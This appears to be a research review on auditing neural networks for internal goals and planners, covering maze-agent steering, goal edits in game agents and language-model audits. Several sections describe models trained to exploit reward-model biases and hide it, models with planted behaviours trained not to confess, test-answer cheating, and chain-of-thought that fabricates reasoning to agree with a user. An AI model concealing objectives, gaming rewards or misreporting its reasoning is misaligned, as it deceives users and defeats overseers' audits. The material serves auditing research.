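In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first asked what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. Their predictions were right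 in 82.4% of the held-out test mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

This is a modest success for listing features, as it removes a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. A planner that only minimized the length of its route would not use that distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, and that the network has several context-dependent goals, much as shard theory would predict.

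They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 numbers in total. By inspecting the channels, they found 11 that were active at the cheese's location.

One test of these channels replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour by tracking the cheese, this should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely action where the routes diverge in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in the same-place cases show that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. Even if the channels tracked the cheese perfectly, moving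 it would not change the action every time, because the best direction at that one square may be the same for two different locations.

Mini and colleagues chose a place in the maze and set the single activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, though some places were much harder to send it to than others.

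They measured this with the *normalized path probability*. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves on the direct path to a square, it is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

which is a typical probability for one correct move. In 13 × 13 mazes without any cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 has a 0.647¹⁰ chance, or 1.3%, of walking a ten-step path without deviating. At 0.695, the chance is 2.6%. The agent can still arrive after a detour, so these low chances don't mean that redirection nearly always failed, but it would be an overstatement to say that one activation controls where the agent goes.

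Moving real cheese to a square attracted the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The edit also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the goal of reaching the corner still affected the agent. The researchers hadn't found channels for the corner, which, unlike the cheese, never moves.

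Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. This complicates the original argument, which assumed that a target is a separable part of a planner. In this network, 11 channels and some unidentified mechanisms together represent the goal, yet the researchers could still redirect the agent. An auditor who deleted one channel might see little change and wrongly conclude that the channel had nothing to do with the goal.

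Nobody has shown that this network searches, and being able to redirect it is not evidence that it does, since turning a thermostat's dial redirects the thermostat too. The maze network must account for walls, so it needs more than a thermostat's single comparison, but it might have learned rules for choosing the next move from the layout and the marked location without predicting where any route ends. The effect of straight-line distance fits a system that responds to nearby cheese at least as well as it fits one that compares plans.

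### Editing a plan, a location or a target

It is easy to make an agent behave differently without changing its goal. If s is the situation as the network represents it, a planner chooses

plan = argmax over p of U(outcome(p, s)).

An experimenter can overwrite the output plan, change s, or change the target U. Each may send the agent somewhere new, but what happens next depends on which one the experimenter changed.

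| What the experimenter edits | What the agent's remaining choices serve | The same edit in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The old target | Probably no longer makes sense |
| A location the network represents | The old target, as if the object were somewhere else | Marks the same square, whatever is there now |
| Target | The new target | Leads to the new target, wherever it is |

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues' successful edits all ended with the boxes on the target squares, where the agent would have put them anyway. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, the network usually formed a better plan once the researchers stopped imposing a bad one. If the edits had replaced whatever makes one plan better than another, we would have no reason to expect the network to return to plans that suited the original task. These experiments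 are therefore evidence that the plan controls the agent's actions and that the edits left the plan's goal unchanged.

When Mini and colleagues replaced channel 55's activations with those from another maze, the agent behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in that maze. It also sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The edit therefore seems to have changed only where the agent sought cheese, and left whatever weighs the cheese against the corner as it was.

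The word "retargeting" is defensible here. If the network's rule is simply "go to the place marked in these channels", then the mark is its target, and changing the mark is the third step of johnswentworth's procedure. This description and one in which the target is cheese predict different things only if someone tries to make the agent pursue another kind of object. Suppose the maze also contains a gem. A researcher could connect the network's own representation of the gem's position to the cheese channels and change nothing else. If the agent then followed the gem through many mazes without anyone choosing a square in each one, the researcher would have replaced "cheese" with "gem", which moving the mark by hand does not do.

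### Attempts to edit other goals

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research from June 2025, describes a direct test of the proposal. Its author thought Sokoban was unsuitable for retargeting and chose Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many of its tasks depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author hoped these dependencies would encourage the agent to learn a general planner that could accept different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

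The first attempt to find the current goal in the agent's activations used linear probes. They could predict the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. But probes on the raw observation did about as well, because the situation usually makes the next sensible task obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals.

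Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as only killing cows or only making torches, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

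Retraining agents to learn the same reward in different game worlds changed many of the same weights, so the changes were not arbitrary. But the penalty may have helped confine the changes to a few weights, and all the copies started from the same agent. The small number of transplanted weights is therefore weaker evidence of a compact "goal" than it first appears.

The author thinks the transplant more likely strengthened reflexes the agent already had than replaced a planner's target. Each goal had its own set of weights, and there was no shared set that could accept an arbitrary goal. All the rewards involved things that are useful in the ordinary game, and it is unclear how the method could produce a goal the agent had never acquired. The effect of combining two transplants is also easier to explain if several influences add up than if a single slot holds the current target.

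*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a 2024 progress report, describes another attempt to make the goal easier to find, this time by changing it often. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid had to pick up a key while avoiding a moving ball. The key colour that earned a high reward changed after each short period, from purple to blue and so on. By the end of each period, the agent usually averaged between 0.9 and 0.95 with that period's colour, out of a maximum of about 1. A single period was too short to learn the task from scratch, so the agent must have kept something useful from one period to the next.

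The author suspects that navigation stays the same while a small part of the network records the colour. This is plausible, but the experiment would give the same results if the network kept two separate skills and training adjusted which one prevailed. To distinguish these explanations, the author planned to find the part that records the colour and edit it so that the agent would collect yellow keys, which no training period had favoured. The report describes this plan but doesn't give a result.

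For agents built to accept a goal as an input, the question is how they use it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that learns representations of situations and goals. In one experiment, researchers made the representation of a patch of the environment match that of the goal. Even when the agent reached the true goal, it often detoured through the patch. In other tests, it headed for the nearest area that resembled the goal, although a shorter path led to the goal itself. It also routed around areas with low similarity to the goal.

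This agent's goal is easy to replace because its designers included an input for it. But someone who read only that input would predict the wrong behaviour, because the agent pursues outcomes that the network represents as similar to the goal. An auditor who has labelled the target correctly still has to find out how the network compares outcomes with it.

### What a convincing test would need

An experiment meant to show that a network has a replaceable target should use a new target that training never rewarded. The yellow key meets this condition, and the gem would too. Researchers should also construct the edit from what they have learned about the network's encoding. If they have to train the agent on the new target first, as in Craftax, the training may have built new reflexes, and transplanting those is weak evidence that the original network had a replaceable target.

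One edit should then work in many layouts. The best layouts would require the agent to start by moving away from the new target, because a simple attraction to it would fail there. Some should place the old and new targets in opposite directions, so that the agent can't move toward both at once.

The researchers also have to measure how much competence the agent keeps. An agent may reach a new target by accident, as the CoinRun agents reached many coins, so it helps to compare three success rates:

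retention = (edited − unedited) / (trained − unedited).

Retention is the edited agent's gain over the original agent in how often it reaches the new target, divided by the same gain for an agent trained on that target from the start. If the original agent reaches the new target by accident 20% of the time, the edited agent reaches it 80% of the time, and the trained agent reaches it 95% of the time, retention is 60/75, or 80%. The edited agent should also avoid hazards as well as it did before the edit.

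Retention could be low because the edit failed to change the goal, or because it changed the goal but left the planner with heuristics suited to the old one. Extra computing time could help distinguish these causes in a network that can use it, as the Sokoban network can. In the corridor, a planner with the wrong heuristic failed with eight checks but would have succeeded with ten. If an edited agent recovers when it has longer to plan, the edit probably changed the goal.

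Researchers also need controls, because large edits can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the target, as Bush and colleagues' random edits sometimes did. One control is to write the old target back in, which should change nothing. Another is to move the real object, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, which gives a standard for how well a location edit could work. It would also help to test the method on two networks whose workings are already known, one with a built-in planner and one trained only to copy that planner's moves. If the method indicates a replaceable target in the copy, it can't be trusted on a network that nobody understands.

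Even an agent that passed all these tests might not be searching. It could have a replaceable target and a formula for steering towards it, like a guided missile. To find out whether the agent predicts outcomes, the researchers would also need to change the rules, as in Helm-Burger's proposed test, for example by making one kind of door open only from the far side.

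## Whether the problem arises in audits of language models

Results from the chess, Sokoban and maze networks may not carry over to language models, because an auditor has no board on which to mark a language model's planned route and cannot list every outcome the model might bring about. Those networks each play one game with fixed rules, while a language model can write about anything. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it first to predict a huge collection of writing, then to act as an assistant. Researchers have audited language models for hidden objectives and looked for planning inside them, but usually in separate experiments.

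### An audit that found a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

The hidden objective was to exploit mistakes made by the *reward model*, a separate network that scores an assistant's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share,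 such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other biases tested whether the model had learned anything more general than 47 habits. One was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training never rewarded the model for writing such verses, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model came to add them about 85% of the time. The model also became more likely to act on new biases described in a prompt.

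Sparse autoencoders deserve less credit for the successful audits than they seem to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. They cite a 2025 study in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

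Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with a different AI auditor. Sparse autoencoders trained only on generic data did not reliably help. They found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. A simple text search of the pretraining data worked well, and an agent that searched for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they expected the cause to be there and spent most of their effort on it.

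### Why this success does not test the original argument

The audit tests the original argument only if the model pursued its objective by internal search. It might have done so by comparing several possible answers, predicting the reward model's score for each and choosing the answer with the highest score. But it could instead have learned to recall the listed biases and act on whichever suited the topic.

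The mechanism Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model looks more like recall. They identified a feature for the biases described in the fictional paper. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. In a conversation about poetry, this feature and several related ones combined with poetry features to promote the extra verse. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

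A simplified formula for this mechanism is

strength of behaviour i = r · cᵢ(s) + hᵢ(s),

where r is the activity of the bias features, cᵢ(s) measures how well the situation s suits behaviour i, and hᵢ(s) is a habit that doesn't depend on r. The last term matters for chocolate. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the support came from ordinary recipe features, and the bias features added only a little. Training had apparently strengthened a general tendency to please reward models and a separate habit of mentioning chocolate.

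Nothing in this formula predicts the score of a finished answer. An auditor who lists features and measures their effects would do well on such a model, as critics of the original argument would expect. However, Lindsey and colleagues traced only a few responses, and their method captures only part of what the model computes, so they could have missed a search.

A conflict between biases could help distinguish recall from search. Suppose that, in the fictional paper, chocolate added one point to a recipe's score and any answer over 100 words lost three. If a recipe was already 100 words long, a model that compared predicted scores would leave the chocolate out, while a model that acted on each bias when its topic came up would probably add it. The combination would have to be new to the model, which could otherwise have learned a rule for it.

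The standard for success also matters. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, an auditor succeeds by establishing that the model has learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. Finding the fictional paper in the training data is enough. This standard is sensible for discovering why a model misbehaves, but an auditor can meet it without finding out how the model uses what it has learned.

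### Planning a rhyme

There is better evidence of planning in a much more harmless task, completing a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this by *improvisation*, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes as writing each token in turn and choosing a rhyme only at the last position. Or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that ended with it.

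Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise. To test whether the model used these features, they suppressed both and added one for "green". This changed the likely last word, but only when they made the change at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped promote "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". They also added "rabbit" or "green" to the plan in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In a poem that began with moonlight, the second line changed from describing a peaceful night to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

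This is look-ahead, because a representation of a later word helps determine an earlier one, but it is weaker evidence of search. The model represented two possible endings at once, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicted the complete line for each and compared the results. Features for the rhyme and the carrot might have activated "rabbit" more strongly than "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or their tools may have failed to detect a plan.

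### How far ahead language models plan

Researchers who only check whether a probe can read future words can easily overestimate planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. They therefore count a representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

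For couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position in the text as a causally active planning site only if swapping in activations there from a run with a different rhyme substantially shifts the model's output towards that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test needs a plan only one word long. A model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely.

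The researchers tested whether "accountant" features promote "an" directly, without any planning, by strengthening them while keeping the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps.

Longer plans were rare. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line with those for another sound, the larger models often wrote the new rhyme, with about 40% accuracy in the best case, compared with 60% for ordinary rhymes. This is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line the model wrote after this change, and found that the remaining words made the new rhyme little easier to reach than the original line did. The models seem to remember the required sound, write most of the line without preparing for a particular word, and find a rhyme near the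 end.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measures both forward and backward planning. The two papers measure the effect on earlier words differently, so a model could meet one standard and not the other. It matters more to an auditor that even the positive results are about planning a rhyme or the answer to a question, not a long sequence of actions towards some outcome in the world.

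Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models do not use one general planning circuit. A model may plan ahead to choose "an" before "accountant" but not to rhyme a couplet, apparently because the first skill improves its predictions more. If larger models develop in the same way, audits are unlikely to find a single planner that stores its target in one place.

But these models may not be representative. Planning improved with size, and the largest model tested is small by commercial standards. When a model learns to predict existing text, training always supplies the correct previous words, so the model never has to continue from its own bad plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own output.

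### Plans written out as text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a practice called *chain-of-thought reasoning*. A model can list several plans, predict the outcome of each and choose one. If it does this in writing, the auditor can do part of the audit by reading the plans, the predicted outcomes and the stated reason for the choice in the transcript, instead of examining activations.

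This also weakens Vendrov's reason for excluding transformers from the argument from subproblems, since a transformer that reads its own output can repeat a computation much as a recurrent network does. Such a model may need an internal planner less, because it can write out work that the Sokoban network has to do in its activations.

Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have already induced models to pursue secret goals and caught the models doing so by reading their chains of thought. Text is also easier to intervene on than activations. For example, an auditor can change the predicted result of one plan and check whether the model chooses another.

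But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on two calculations. For the square root of 0.64, its internal computation matched its written reasoning. For a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't compute directly, the prompt included an answer supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from this answer to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, then wrote that result as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing features on this backward path made the false result less likely.

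In that case, the written reasoning was a search for a way to justify agreeing with the person, but the transcript did not show that agreement was the target. This is a small version of the original problem. An auditor who checked every written step might notice that the cosine was wrong but would not learn why the model chose that number.

A model can also leave out the reason for its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited its activations to represent a penalty for even numbers instead, it gave odd numbers more often.

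This shows that the model used what it represented about the reward, but not what it was aiming for. In the terms used for the maze network, the edit changed the model's information about its situation, not its target. A model that aimed for the reward would switch to odd numbers after the edit, but so would a model that aimed to follow all its instructions and no longer represented a conflict between them.

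### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

A single hidden objective is a narrow test of auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a set of 56 models with 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

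An AI agent investigated each model, submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one other tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
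| Varied openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Edits to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's written output, and a second language model generated the varied inputs. Tools that read or edited activations did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

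Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoders found relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't guess the behaviour. The failure came at the last step of the audit, where the auditor has to infer what the features are for, so a better feature list would not have fixed it.

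The benchmark doesn't test the original argument either. Several of the behaviours are habits, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A few involve an outcome, such as making users emotionally attached to the model, but the training did not require the model to search for ways to achieve it. The low success rates therefore show that auditors can fail even without hidden search, and are not evidence of it.

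A failed audit might also mean that there was little to find. A benchmark can measure how well auditors find a goal only if the model has that goal. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. The standard was strict, and a model that failed may still have had a weaker form of the behaviour.

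### Turning activations into descriptions

A *natural language autoencoder* avoids the need for a fixed list of features. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under investigation. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training reduces the average squared error,

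L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. Before this training, both models practise on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the descriptions tend to be nonsense. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool that converts a model's activations into text descriptions and converts descriptions back into vectors. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed it to mention a mouse, converted both descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

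In the hidden-objective audit, this tool succeeded where sparse autoencoders had failed. Agents that could only chat with the model and read descriptions of its activations discovered that it was exploiting known reward-model biases. The agents had no access to the training data, and the autoencoder was not trained on the invented documents. Some descriptions even named the Oxford study.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents. When a vector suggested the topic, the verbalizer may have added some details from its own weights. The resulting description would still help an auditor discover the objective, but it would be weaker evidence that the activation at that moment contained everything described.

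Other tests suggest that the descriptions do depend on the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Several models were given the same text, so a verbalizer that only repeated it could not have told their words apart. Descriptions of a model's activations named that model's word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after such training, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

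### Naming a state and explaining its role

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than occasional mistakes, because the training objective does not measure whether a description correctly explains what an activation does.

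A description of an activation might include two claims, that it responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recreate the vector from the first claim alone. If so, the reconstruction might be just as good if the second claim were deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. With that replacement, the description would still identify the activation correctly but would explain it wrongly.

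When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas. They replaced these with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention gives evidence about what the features contribute to the answer, whereas a good reconstruction would show only that a description had picked out the right activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Losing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these were claims about the text the model had read, not about the role of an activation. False claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that closeness to the subject itself helps the reconstructor. The rate of false claims stayed roughly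 the same throughout training, although it should have fallen if the objective penalised falsehood effectively.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a similar prediction. The autoencoders' descriptions could be matched perfectly to their own activations among those from other texts. But when the researchers made one claim in a description false, the altered version still identified the right activation 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. The signal favouring the truth was far too weak to rely on for a single claim.

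Suppose a description of an activation in a planner, such as the two-switch robot, states that the robot predicts it will end up inside and is trying to get there. The prediction alone may be enough to identify the activation, so the reconstruction could be good even if the robot is trying to stay outside. To detect this mistake, the auditor would have to change the predicted outcome and see which action the robot then chose.

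Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors need them most, in models in ordinary use. Researchers know a test model's hidden objective because they put it there, but with an ordinary model they have no known objective to check against. An auditor can still edit the ordinary model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts, but a hidden objective may affect behaviour only in situations the auditor hasn't thought to test.

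Better training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and expose a silent fabrication. They improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions, and by reducing false claims. Every measure improved early in training, but some auditing measures got worse as training continued.

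### Whether any audit has recovered a planner's target

None of these audits recovered the target of an internal planner in a language model. The successful ones found planted objectives without showing that the models searched for ways to achieve them. The studies of planning found representations of future words but did not trace them back to a broader goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing an action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, back to its causes, but they leave this to future work.

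The rhyme experiment comes closest. The model chooses the words in the middle of a line partly to prepare for "rabbit", which acts as a temporary target. Lindsey and colleagues read this target from the activations and replaced it with "green", and the model wrote a new line towards that word. This resembles retargeting, and it worked in many poems. But the target lasted for only one line, and the experiment did not show why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit", which an auditor looking for the model's learned goal would need to know.

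A direct test could use the control suggested for retargeting experiments by auditing one language model known to plan and another trained only to copy its answers. If auditors reported the same target for both, they would have described the behaviour without finding the planner.
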